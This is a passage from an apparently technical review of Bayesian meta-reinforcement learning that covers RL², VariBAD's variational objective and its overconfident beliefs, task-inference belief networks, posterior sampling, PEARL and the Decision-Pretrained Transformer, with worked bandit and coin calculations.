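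RL² could beat the Gittins method in these experiments because they had a fixed last pull, and the method's Bayes-optimality result does not cover that case. The method gives each arm an index, the sure payout per pull that would be just as attractive as having that arm available, and pulls the arm with the highest index. This is optimal when pulls go on forever and rewards are discounted by a constant factor per pull. Lattimore (2015) points out in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the result does not carry over to a finite number of pulls.

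The earlier two-pull example shows why. On the last pull the agent should choose arm B, whose known payout of 0.55 is above A's average of 0.5, but an infinite-horizon index doesn't depend on the number of remaining pulls. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's index is above 0.55, so an agent following the index pulls A even on the last pull and loses 0.05 on average. RL² trains on trials of a fixed length and can learn to stop exploring in time. Lattimore studies a version of the index that does depend on the remaining pulls and falls towards the arm's observed average as the end approaches. Even that version isn't always Bayes-optimal, so Wang and colleagues were wrong to describe Gittins indices as optimal for a finite horizon.

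RL²'s lead over Gittins, 83.5 to 82.8, is small. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.3 because the best of the ten arms varies from machine to machine. Beating Gittins also does not prove that RL² was Bayes-optimal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, states that the number of belief states in an exact solution grows as the number of pulls to the power of twice the number of arms. For ten arms and 100 pulls, that is on the order of 10⁴⁰ states, so there was no exact optimum to compare with.

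### Random MDPs

Bandits have no state transitions, so Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with ten states and five actions. They drew each action's mean reward from a normal distribution and its transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution. Each episode lasted ten steps. The strongest alternatives to RL² were BEB, which adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and OPSRL, an optimistic form of posterior sampling.

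| Episodes per trial | Best alternative | RL² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
| 25 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 |
| 50 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to exploiting sooner. Ten episodes give the agent 100 steps, far too few to learn the whole MDP. (They count 140 unknown quantities, but ten states and five actions give 450 free transition probabilities and 50 mean rewards.) An agent trained for exactly ten episodes can settle early for a fairly good policy, whereas general-purpose methods keep exploring as if more episodes would follow. As with the bandits, the advantage disappears in longer trials. A Bayes-optimal agent would not fall behind at any trial length.

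### Why long trials went badly

The network might have lacked the size or memory to carry out a good strategy over 500 pulls, or reinforcement learning might have failed to find one that the network could carry out. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the Gittins strategy's choices on the bandits and trained the same network architecture to reproduce them by supervised learning. The resulting policy performed as well as Gittins on new bandits.

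The Gittins player uses only the history, unlike the all-knowing expert of the previous section. The network receives the same history, so it can copy the player's exploration too. With suitable weights, this architecture can therefore play as well as Gittins. Reinforcement learning did not find such weights, so the shortfall lay in the outer optimisation. The test does not prove that the network could also represent the exact Bayes-optimal policy, which depends on the number of remaining pulls.

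The training settings suggest some reasons. Duan and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but reported undiscounted totals. In a trial of 500 pulls, the first 100 then carry about 64% of the weight in training, and the last pull counts for less than 1% of the first. The benefit of exploring 50 arms comes mostly late in the trial, so the training objective undervalued exploration. The settings for estimating advantages also meant that rewards more than a few pulls away counted almost entirely through the baseline's predictions. If the baseline misestimated the value of information, the policy would get little credit for collecting it. The imitation test bypassed all of these factors, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

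Architecture can matter even when capacity is not the limit, because some networks are easier to train. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) kept TRPO but replaced the recurrent memory with convolutions and attention, which gave the network direct access to earlier steps. With 50 arms, this raised the total reward over 500 pulls only from 438.9 to 442.6. Over 1,000 pulls, the reward was 889.8, compared with 847.4 for a recurrent network and 944.1 for Gittins, so more than half of the recurrent network's gap to Gittins remained. These are early results, and later sections cover better-tuned recurrent agents and transformers.

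### Paying for information

In the experiments so far, an agent can learn a lot while pulling arms that already look promising. Wang and colleagues built a harder case with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random for each trial, gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but its reward identified the best arm. For example, a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 gave 5.

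The first pull of an ordinary arm earns 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the informative arm. But an agent that starts with the informative arm can then earn 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the winner is found gives an expected total of 11. The trained agent learned to pull the informative arm first. Thompson sampling searched the ordinary arms, even with the correct prior, because it acts as if one of the possible tasks were the true one, and the informative arm isn't the best arm in any of them.

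Wang and colleagues made the task easier by giving the network each possible reward as a separate input. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, removed this help. Their RL² agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return on ordinary two-armed bandits, but on this task training settled on a flawed policy. The agent learned to sacrifice reward by pulling the informative arm first, but it didn't consistently use what it learned from that pull.

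Kuo and colleagues then trained an agent with the same layer sizes but added networks that predicted the next observation and reward from its memory. This agent learned the optimal policy. Predicting the next reward directly trains the network to remember which arm the clue identified, whereas return reinforces that memory only if the policy already acts on it. In the new agent, return trained only the part that chose actions, and prediction alone trained the memory.

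## VariBAD: a learned posterior that the policy can read

In RL², one memory state both records what the agent has learned about the task and supports its choice of action, and it is trained only on return. VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL, separates task inference from action selection. One part of the system learns to infer the task by predicting rewards and transitions, and outputs an explicit probability distribution. A separate policy network chooses actions based on the environment state and this distribution, which serves as an approximate belief, so the method closely follows the BAMDP. Zintgraf and colleagues introduced VariBAD in 2020 and extended it in 2021 with more experiments and tests of the main design choices.

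### From history to belief to action

VariBAD does not require the designer to say how the tasks differ. It assumes that a short list of numbers, m, can describe any task in the distribution. Once m is known, the same reward function and the same transition function apply to every task:

R(r | s, a, s′, m) and T(s′ | s, a, m).

Training determines what each component of m represents. In the racing game, one component might represent how slippery the track is. The agent never observes m, so m is a latent variable.

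The encoder is a recurrent network, much like the one in RL². After every step it updates its memory and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of m. These define a Gaussian distribution q(m | past), which is the approximate belief, where "past" is everything the agent has observed so far in the trial. A second network, the decoder, takes a value of m drawn from the belief and predicts rewards and next states.

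The policy receives the environment state and the mean and variance of each latent component, so with five components the belief is ten numbers. The variances let the policy respond differently to a track that is certainly slippery and one that is only probably slippery.

After meta-training, the agent no longer needs the decoder. At each step, the encoder updates the belief and the policy picks an action. Like RL², the method needs no search to act. Zintgraf and colleagues note that without the decoder and its training objective, the method reduces to RL².

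### The evidence lower bound

The encoder has no correct beliefs to imitate, since nobody has computed them. It learns instead from complete trials, by helping to make the observed rewards and transitions probable under the model. Take a trial that has reached step t, and call everything after that step the future. Since m is unobserved, the probability of the whole trial is an average over all its possible values:

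log p(past, future) = log ∫ p(past, future | m) × p(m) dm.

With a neural network as the decoder, this integral has no exact solution. Variational inference replaces it with a lower bound that one can estimate from samples. First multiply and divide by q(m), short for q(m | past), which turns the integral into an average over the belief:

log p(past, future) = log E_q[ p(past, future | m) × p(m) / q(m) ].

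The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives

log p(past, future) ≥ E_q[ log p(past, future | m) ] − KL(q(m) ‖ p(m)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term measures prediction. For a value of m drawn from the belief, the decoder should give a high probability to what happened in the trial. Once m is given, the steps separate, so apart from a term for the first state,

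log p(past, future | m) = Σ [ log p(s′ | s, a, m) + log p(r | s, a, s′, m) ], summed over all steps.

The actions appear only as inputs, because the policy is not part of the task. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the prior, E_q[ log q(m) − log p(m) ]. It penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the belief should become more specific only where the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. During training, the system draws m by adding scaled random noise to the mean, so that the gradient can pass through the draw to the encoder.

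VariBAD's encoder receives only the past, but its decoder is trained to predict the future as well, whereas an ordinary variational autoencoder reconstructs only its input. After three steps of a 60-step trial, for example, the encoder receives those three steps and the decoder is scored on all 60. This is possible because training uses completed trials. Zintgraf and colleagues chose this target so that the belief would support predictions about states the agent has not yet visited. The training objective sums a separate bound for each step of the trial, or for a random sample of steps if the trial is long.

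VariBAD also changes the prior as the trial proceeds. The initial prior is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each component. At each later step, the previous belief becomes the prior, as in Bayes' rule, and the second term becomes KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁). This term penalizes the encoder for how much the belief changes at that step, rather than how far it has moved since the start of the trial.

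The 2021 paper compared several variants of this term. In a gridworld, the belief's variance under a fixed prior rose sharply after the agent found the goal, because the objective kept pulling the belief back towards its initial uncertainty. Without the term, the variance collapsed and performance fell slightly. With the moving prior, the variance shrank during exploration and dropped once the agent knew where the goal was.

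### Keeping policy gradients out of the encoder

The complete objective is

expected return + λ × Σ ELBOₜ, summed over the steps of the trial,

where λ sets the weight of prediction against return. In principle both parts could train the encoder, since the policy's return depends on the belief it receives. In their main experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues blocked this path. The ELBO trains the encoder and decoder, return trains the policy, and the policy treats the belief as if it were part of its observation.

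VariBAD trains the encoder separately from the policy, partly for speed. It trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which goes over each batch of data several times, so if return also trained the encoder, the system would have to recompute every belief after each update. Separate training also removes the need to tune λ and keeps the two gradients from interfering. Training the encoder on return as well improved results slightly in one simulated robot task and hurt them considerably in another, depending on the balance between the two losses.

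The policy trains only on recent trials, while the encoder and decoder train on a larger store of older ones. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, 2020) later trained the policy on stored data as well and needed considerably less interaction with the environment.

The encoder and the policy still depend on each other, because the policy determines what data the encoder gets. If rewards are rare and the agent never finds one, the encoder has no way to tell tasks apart. In their paper on exploration in hyper-state space, Zintgraf and colleagues added a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar combinations of state and belief. They point out that beliefs carry little task information early in meta-training, which makes this bonus less meaningful then. They therefore added a second bonus for visiting places where the decoder predicts badly. Both bonuses shrink during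 meta-training, so the final agent is not rewarded for exploration itself.

### Searching a 5×5 grid

A small gridworld allows a direct comparison with Bayes-optimal behaviour. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5×5 grid and looks for a goal it cannot see. The goal is equally likely to be in any cell that is not close to the start. Each step gives a reward of −0.1 on an ordinary cell and 1 on the goal, so the agent gains by finding the goal and staying there. An episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the corner while the goal stays in place. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD to maximise the total return over four episodes, or 60 steps. Only the rewards differ between tasks, so the decoder predicted only rewards.

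The exact belief here assigns equal probability to every possible goal cell the agent has not yet visited and zero to every visited cell without a reward. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells while avoiding those it has already visited. If it has not found the goal by the end of the first episode, the unsearched cells lie on a shortest path from the corner. From the second episode on, it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start.

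VariBAD learned a similar sweep. Averaged over 20 training runs, it matched the informed agent from the third episode on. Posterior sampling, which picks one possible goal and walks straight to it, needed six episodes. Four of the 20 VariBAD runs produced the exact Bayes-optimal strategy. In the others, the cells left to search in the second episode were not all on a shortest path, so the agent took a few extra steps.

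RL² never found the exact strategy in 20 runs, but its average return was also very close to the optimum. So in this gridworld, an explicit belief made only a small difference to behaviour over the training horizon. The difference was clearer when the test ran for two more episodes. RL² got worse after the fourth episode, while VariBAD's belief stayed concentrated on the goal and it continued to perform well.

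Because the belief is explicit, researchers can also pass it through the decoder to see the predicted chance of a reward in each cell. In a representative trial, this chance was high for unvisited cells and fell to about zero for cells the agent had searched. Once the agent found the goal, the predictions matched the true reward function, the belief's variances dropped close to zero, and its means settled.

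However, the predicted probabilities were slightly too high compared with the exact belief. One possible cause is that the decoder learns from every step the agent spends in a cell, and an agent that finds the goal stays there. Suppose ten cells remain, and the agent spends one step in a given cell if it is empty but five if it holds the goal. The cell holds the goal in only one trial in ten, but over many trials 5 out of 14 steps there are rewarded. A decoder that matches how often steps are rewarded will therefore overstate the probability that the cell holds the goal.

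The latent variances also rose a little before the agent found the goal, even though it kept ruling out cells. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the standard Gaussian may not be the best initial prior and that one could learn this prior too.

De Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, found the same general pattern in other agents with Gaussian beliefs. The beliefs became less uncertain over a trial and changed less and less from step to step. Exact posteriors usually do this too, but a belief can also settle too soon or with too much confidence. The encoder's objective shows what the encoder is trained to approximate.

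### Does the objective lead to the true posterior?

Suppose that the decoder is fixed and correct, that the prior is p(m), and that the encoder may output any distribution at all, Gaussian or not. Many different futures can follow the same past, and the encoder has to give one answer for all of them. Its average score for that past is

E_q[ log p(m) + log p(past | m) + E[ log p(future | m) ] − log q(m) ],

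where the inner average runs over the futures that may follow. Up to a constant, this is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to another distribution, so the score is highest when q equals that distribution:

q(m) ∝ p(m) × p(past | m) × exp( E[ log p(future | m) ] ).

The first two factors come from Bayes' rule. The third appears because the belief is trained to predict data that the encoder has not seen. The best q therefore differs from the posterior unless this third factor has the same value for every task that is still possible.

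A calculation with coins shows the size of the effect. A coin lands heads with probability 0.5 or 0.9, both equally likely, and ten tosses are still to come. Averaged over the two coins, 70% of these tosses will be heads. The expected log-probability of the future is then

- for the fair coin, 10 × log 0.5 = −6.931;
- for the biased coin, 10 × (0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1) = −7.645.

The difference of 0.714 multiplies the odds of the fair coin by e^0.714, or about 2.04. The best q therefore gives the fair coin a probability of 0.67 even before the first toss, which lowers the predicted chance of heads from 0.70 to 0.63. The fair coin gains because it never scores very badly, whereas the biased coin gives each tail a probability of only 0.1 and so scores very badly on any future with many tails.

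| Tosses seen | Tosses to come | True posterior for the fair coin | Best q for the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One head | 9 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| One tail | 9 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| None | 100 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

VariBAD sets the belief before the first step to the standard Gaussian, so the distortion can begin only after the first observation. That one observation is enough for the objective to favour an overconfident belief. After a single tail, the chance that the coin is biased should be one in six, but the favoured belief puts it below 1%. The extra factor disappears at the end of the trial, when no future steps remain. It tends to matter most at the beginning, when the agent has to decide how much to explore.

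The trouble comes from the position of the logarithm. VariBAD's objective contains the average of log p(future | m) over the belief. If the encoder's score were instead the logarithm of the average, log E_q[ p(future | m) ], it would measure the belief's overall prediction by log-loss, and the true posterior would be optimal, as in the earlier argument about prediction. But moving the logarithm inside the average is what makes the bound easy to estimate.

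*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for encoders that receive only part of the data the model has to explain. An agent's correct belief now is the ordinary average of the beliefs it might hold at the end of the trial, weighted by how likely each one is. The ELBO leads instead to a rescaled geometric average, which gives a task zero probability if even one plausible future would rule it out.

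In one of their examples, the encoder sees no data at all, so the correct answer is the prior, with a variance of 1. The objective favours a variance of 0.1, the same as if the encoder had seen the data point. (The paper gives an even smaller value, 1/91, but this does not follow from the model it describes.)

The gap closes when the future would reveal nothing more about the latent variable. In the gridworld this happens as soon as the agent finds the goal, so the sharp belief that VariBAD shows from then on is correct under both the objective and Bayes' rule. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the gap is also harmless on many standard benchmarks because their dynamics are deterministic. The gap mattered on harder data. When their model generated images of handwritten digits row by row, letting the encoder see the whole image during training raised the bound on the log-likelihood from −98.99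 to −88.45. An agent in the middle of a trial cannot see future observations. Bayer and colleagues advise caution in using an encoder that sees only the past as a substitute for exact Bayesian updating, which is how VariBAD uses its encoder.

### Counting the past more than once

The calculation above kept the prior fixed, but VariBAD uses the previous belief as its prior, which adds a second departure from Bayes' rule. The previous belief already includes the earlier observations, so a correct update should multiply it only by the likelihood of the newest one, but VariBAD's decoder has to reconstruct the entire past at every step.

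If we ignore the future and optimise the belief one step at a time, the odds in favour of the fair coin are 5 to 1 after one tail and should be 25 to 1 after a second. But if the second update starts from 5 to 1 and multiplies by the likelihood of both tails, the odds become 125 to 1. After ten such updates, the belief would contain 55 likelihood factors instead of ten.

The actual objective is more complicated, because its gradient also adjusts the previous belief. This pulls each belief towards the average of the beliefs that may follow it, which an exact posterior always equals. In the coin example, the first toss is a head with probability 0.7 and a tail with probability 0.3. The average of the next beliefs is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 0.5, the same as the current one. When Zintgraf and colleagues blocked that part of the gradient, performance fell markedly in all three environments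 they tested, and the loss of this pull may help to explain why.

The gridworld experiment also gave the Kullback–Leibler term a weight of only 0.01. If the encoder could choose any q, this would have the same effect as counting every observation 100 times. A learned decoder can offset some of this by making less extreme predictions, so the weight alone does not tell us how overconfident the trained agent was. It does show that training on an ELBO is not enough to make the variance a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

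Such changes are common. De Vries and colleagues' 2025 paper lists both the moving prior and the adjustable weight among the changes practitioners make because the original bound is not a practical training objective. Their later method, *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026), stays closer to Bayes' rule, with a bound for the belief that covers only the past and starts from a fixed prior. If the model of the tasks is correct and the encoder is flexible enough, the optimum of such a bound is the true posterior. In practice, the method starts from a belief stored a set number of steps earlier and scores the data since then, which avoids counting older observations again.

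### Why a distorted belief can be good enough

Zintgraf and colleagues found that the agent did worse when the decoder predicted only the past, even though this avoids any distortion of the belief that predicting the future might cause. In the gridworld, this decoder gave every cell a low chance of reward until the agent had found the goal. That was correct for the cells the agent had visited, and the loss did not test predictions for the others. Predicting only the next step also gave too weak a training signal. Predicting only the future led to good performance, but the decoder then predicted rewards in some cells the agent had already searched, because the agent seldom returned to them and the loss rarely penalized the errors.

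The calculation took the decoder as given, so these results do not contradict it. VariBAD trains the decoder together with the encoder, which changes what m has to represent. Suppose six cells remain unsearched, and each value of m stands for a goal in one particular cell. For each cell, some plausible future rules it out, so no value of m fits every plausible future. Training can avoid this by creating a value of m that means "the goal is in one of these six cells". The decoder then predicts a moderate chance of reward in each cell, so the uncertainty is in the decoder's predictions rather than in the belief.

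A latent variable of this kind describes what the agent knows as well as what the task is, so the variance of q may be small even when the agent is unsure where the goal is. The decoder's predictions can still be useful, but they are not a full posterior. Given m, the decoder predicts each step separately, so it can assign a one-in-six chance to each cell without representing that exactly one of them holds the goal.

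VariBAD can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour even when q is not the Bayesian posterior, because the policy never applies the laws of probability to q. It learns from return which action works best for each set of means and variances. In the coin example, the distorted belief is 0.25 after a head and 0.99 after a tail, while the correct values are 0.36 and 0.83. A policy can learn the right response to either pair of numbers, provided that histories that call for different actions still produce different beliefs.

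This defence may fail if overconfidence pushes many different beliefs so close to 0 or 1 that a network cannot tell them apart. It also fails for any use that treats the probabilities as accurate, such as sampling tasks from the belief, planning with the decoder or telling a person how sure the agent is. And because the policy learned its responses on the training distribution, the same numbers may mean something else if that distribution changes. VariBAD supports the claim that a trained agent can hold useful task information in a readable form, but its objective does not guarantee that this form is the posterior.

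### Learning the belief from task labels

A more direct approach is possible when the designer knows which task the simulator has drawn. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) trained a belief network to predict a task label w, such as the location of a goal or the payout probabilities of a slot machine. The network takes only the history as input and outputs a distribution over labels, b(w | past). Its loss is −log b(w | past) for the true label. The agent needs no labels at test time.

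This objective does have the true posterior as its optimum. In meta-training data, the tasks behind a given history, and therefore their labels, occur in the proportions of the posterior. Among trials whose first toss is a tail, five-sixths have the fair coin. The best prediction after one tail is therefore a 0.83 probability of the fair coin, whereas an objective like VariBAD's would favour 0.99. Training does not need the posterior as a target, because each trial's label is an exact sample from it.

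Minimising the log-loss minimises KL(p ‖ b), the divergence from the posterior p to the network's output b, whereas maximising an ELBO minimises KL(b ‖ p). The direction affects which errors remain when the network cannot represent the exact posterior. Humplik and colleagues predicted each component of a multi-component label separately, and expected this to overstate the uncertainty.

Because the posterior does not depend on which policy collected the data, trials from earlier policies also remain valid for training. VariBAD's target does depend on the policy because it includes the future, so what an agent did after a given history affects the best q for that history. Old data still caused problems for the belief network, because they contained different histories from those of the current policy. The network generalised well only with a limit on how much information its internal layers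 could carry.

The rest of the design resembles VariBAD, in that the belief network is trained without using return and the policy gets its information from that network. Even though the inference target is correct, the policy reads the network's last hidden layer instead of its final posterior probabilities, because that layer contains more information. In early experiments, giving the policy samples from the learned posterior worked less well.

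Agents with a belief network did better than a recurrent agent similar to RL² on most tasks, including a 20-armed bandit with 100 pulls and several searches for hidden targets. The exception was a simple search task with PPO, which discards old data and so left the belief network too little to learn from.

The hardest test was Numpad, where a rolling robot has to touch tiles on a 3×3 grid in a hidden order. Each sequence has up to four tiles, and successive tiles are neighbours. The robot earns a reward the first time it gets each further part of the sequence right, and it has to remember attempts from more than 100 steps earlier. The belief network's output shows that it had learned the structure of the prior, because after the agent had found the first two tiles, the network spread its probability for the third over neighbouring tiles only. The agent with the belief network also did better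 than one whose policy network had to predict the label as an extra output, so using a separate network for inference helped beyond the value of the labels alone.

Humplik and colleagues also tried three other labels on Numpad: an index number for each training task, a learned description of the task, and the action an expert on the task would choose. All helped, but the full task description worked best. Predictions of the expert's action and of the learned description were more prone to overfitting. A practical weakness of the approach is that someone has to supply a good description of every training task, whereas VariBAD needs only the trials.

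Even with a correct target, the agents still needed many training tasks. Numpad has 704 possible sequences, and the researchers used 90% of them (more than 600) for training, but the agents did not fully generalise to the rest.

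## Posterior sampling: acting on one guess about the task

When Humplik and colleagues gave their policy a single sample from the belief, it did worse than when it could read the belief network's full summary. Many meta-RL methods nevertheless work from such samples, because an agent that acts on one guess at a time never has to plan with its uncertainty. This is posterior sampling, which repeats four steps:

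1. Draw one task from the belief.
2. Find the policy that would be best if this task were the true one.
3. Follow that policy for an episode.
4. Update the belief with what happened, and draw again.

Strens brought the idea from bandits to MDPs in 2000 under the name "Bayesian dynamic programming". Osband, Van Roy and Russo renamed it in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) because the method is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation of this". It uses the same belief as a Bayes-optimal agent and differs only in how it acts on that belief. The policy from step 2 is meant for an agent that already knows the task, so it never gives up reward for information. Exploration comes only from the variation between guesses, and the agent tries each policy with the probability that it is the best one under the current belief.

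### The two pulls again

In the earlier example, arm A's payout probability is unknown and arm B's is known to be 0.55. A value drawn for A exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45, so the agent starts with A 45% of the time. Its first pull earns 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275 on average. The agent then updates its belief and draws a new value for A.

| First pull | How often | Chance of pulling A next | A's expected payout | Expected payout of second pull |
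|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.528 |
| A, and it wins | 0.225 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.631 |
| A, and it loses | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.333 | 0.506 |

The chance that A's probability exceeds 0.55 is 1 − 0.55² after a win and 0.45² after a loss. The second pull earns 0.546 on average, for a total of about 1.074. Always pulling B earns 1.10, and the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.108.

More than half the time the agent starts with B and learns nothing about A. When it tries A and gets no reward, it still returns to A one time in five, although A's expected chance of reward is now only one third.

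Posterior sampling compares better in longer trials. With four pulls, it earns 2.206, slightly more than the 2.20 from always pulling B. The Bayes-optimal policy earns 2.34.

If the agent had kept its first guess for both pulls, it would have earned only 1.055, so redrawing helps here. But when it takes several steps to learn anything about the task, redrawing at every step can be much worse than keeping one guess. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be at either end, five steps away. An agent that redraws at each step moves back and forth at random and takes 25 steps on average to reach an end, while one that keeps its guess takes five.

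### Low cost and long-run guarantees

Posterior sampling takes little compute because step 2 solves an ordinary MDP with known rules. In each episode, the agent draws one sample from its belief and makes one plan, without looking ahead over future beliefs.

It also has guarantees on regret, the difference between what someone who knew the task would have earned and what the agent earned. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Osband and colleagues proved that the expected regret after T steps is at most of the order of

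H × S × √(A × T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Because this grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the sampled task and the true task have the same probability distribution. The best possible return is therefore the same in both tasks on average, so expected regret equals the difference between the policy's expected return in the sampled task and its expected return in the true task. The agent loses reward only at states and actions where the sampled task differs from the true one, and following the policy produces data about those states and actions.

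In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) tightened the bound to about √(S × A × H³ × K) for K episodes, a factor of √S below the 2013 result. The bound holds for any prior, including one where learning about one state changes the belief about another. If the rules may differ from step to step within an episode, no algorithm can achieve a slower growth rate on the hardest priors. If the rules stay fixed, the bound is still a factor of √H above the best possible rate. The proof assumes exact sampling and planning, which a trained network does not provide.

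These guarantees matter less for the short trials of meta-RL. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than H × K over K episodes of H steps, and the leading term of the new bound falls below that maximum only after S × A × H episodes. For a 5×5 grid with five actions and 15 steps, that is 1,875 episodes, whereas posterior sampling needed about six in the previous section's gridworld, where the prior left only the goal's location uncertain. An agent can therefore have a good long-run bound and still waste its early episodes, or never pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm problem.

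The averages in these bounds also assume that the prior is correct. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that if an agent's prior gives the best action too little chance of being best, the agent may hardly ever try it, and the loss per step may not fall to zero. One response is to learn the prior from earlier tasks, as *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) does with a Gaussian prior over action values.

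### PEARL

PEARL, short for probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL, is the best-known meta-RL method built on this idea. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) represents the task by a latent variable z, much as VariBAD does with m. PEARL's policy receives one value of z drawn from the belief, whereas VariBAD's receives the belief's means and variances. The agent keeps that value for a whole episode, then updates the belief and draws another. It does not plan at test time, because the policy network has already learned how to act for each z.

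The encoder looks at each transition c (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) separately and outputs a Gaussian factor Ψ for it. The belief is the product of these factors:

q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × … × Ψ(z | c_N).

A product of Gaussians is Gaussian. Its inverse variance is the sum of the factors' inverse variances, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by inverse variance. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the product, which is right for an MDP that stays fixed. A recurrent encoder reached similar performance but trained more slowly.

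The product looks like Bayes' rule but omits the prior. The exact posterior is the prior multiplied by N likelihoods, so if N factors have to produce it alone, each must include the N-th root of the prior. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* criticises PEARL because the encoder's correct output for a given transition therefore depends on how many other transitions there are. Multiplying in the prior once, as a separate factor, would remove this dependence. The paper's own method uses a linear model with an exact posterior update.

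PEARL's training signal is also further from Bayesian inference than VariBAD's. The encoder learns mainly from the critic, a network that predicts the return of each action given z, and is penalized when q moves away from a standard Gaussian. As a result, z needs to contain only what helps to predict returns, and nothing in the objective makes q match the true posterior over tasks. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder this way worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards.

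The main practical gain was in meta-training. PEARL trains its policy and critic off-policy, using stored data from earlier versions of the policy, whereas the policies of RL² and the original VariBAD learn only from recent data. PEARL's encoder still needs recent data similar to what it will receive at test time, and performance fell markedly when its data was sampled from everything stored. On six families of simulated locomotion tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50–100% better on five of them. These scores exclude the first two episodes in each task, so they don't reflect any reward lost to early exploration.

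*Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar method, MAESN, which also draws a latent variable once per episode so that the agent does not change its plan at every step. MAESN adapts the mean and variance of the latent distribution by policy gradient, moving them towards values that earned more reward, rather than using an encoder to infer the task. The agent's first guesses come from a learned prior, but the later updates are optimisation steps, not applications of Bayes' rule.

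### One goal per episode

A navigation task shows how long an agent can take to adapt when it acts on one guess at a time. A point robot starts at the centre of a semicircle of radius 1 and looks for a goal on the arc, receiving a reward only near the goal. Rakelly and colleagues' version used 100 goals for training and 100 others for testing. They gave the agent a more informative reward during meta-training because learning from the sparse one was too hard. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. It also reached a higher final reward than MAESN, with about 1 million steps of meta-training compared with MAESN's 100 million. A version of PEARL without randomness in z failed because it could explore only through fresh noise in each action.

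Zintgraf and colleagues compared PEARL with VariBAD on this task, with a reward radius of 0.2. In their example trials, PEARL picked a possible goal, went there and kept to that guess until the episode ended. VariBAD moved along the arc until it found the reward, which it could do within one episode. Both returned quickly to a goal once they had found it. Averaged over goals, VariBAD adapted much faster than PEARL. RL² was also fast, but less stable beyond the three episodes it had trained for.

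Better inference would not have closed this gap. Each visit to a point on the arc checks a stretch about 0.4 long, and the arc is about 3.14 long, so covering it takes at least eight visits. Even with an exact belief and perfectly spaced guesses, an agent that checks one point per episode would need 4.4 episodes on average to find the goal.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) can in theory produce the same behaviour as PEARL, which draws its guess explicitly, without representing a guess. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train the transformer to predict the best action for a state in some task, given that state and a set of past interactions with the task. For a bandit, drawing actions from the transformer's ideal output amounts to posterior sampling, by the earlier argument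 about imitating experts.

On five-armed bandits with up to 500 pulls, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB, even though its training never rewarded exploration. It also learned structure that the algorithm used to collect its training data did not exploit. When the arms' payouts depended linearly on a few hidden features, Lee and colleagues collected the data with a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT still came close to LinUCB, which is given the features in advance. DPT could outperform the algorithm that collected its data because it was trained to predict the true best arm, not the arms chosen in the data.

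In a 10×10 room with a hidden goal, DPT also reached a higher final return than RL² on goals outside its training set.

Lee and colleagues proved that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same distribution of behaviour under three conditions. First, the transformer must fit the training distribution exactly for every possible history. The other two conditions concern how the agent interprets its own actions. The actions in the recorded interactions must depend only on the history, not on hidden knowledge of the task. In tasks with several steps, the model must also see what it has done so far in the current episode.

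### The agent's own actions are not evidence

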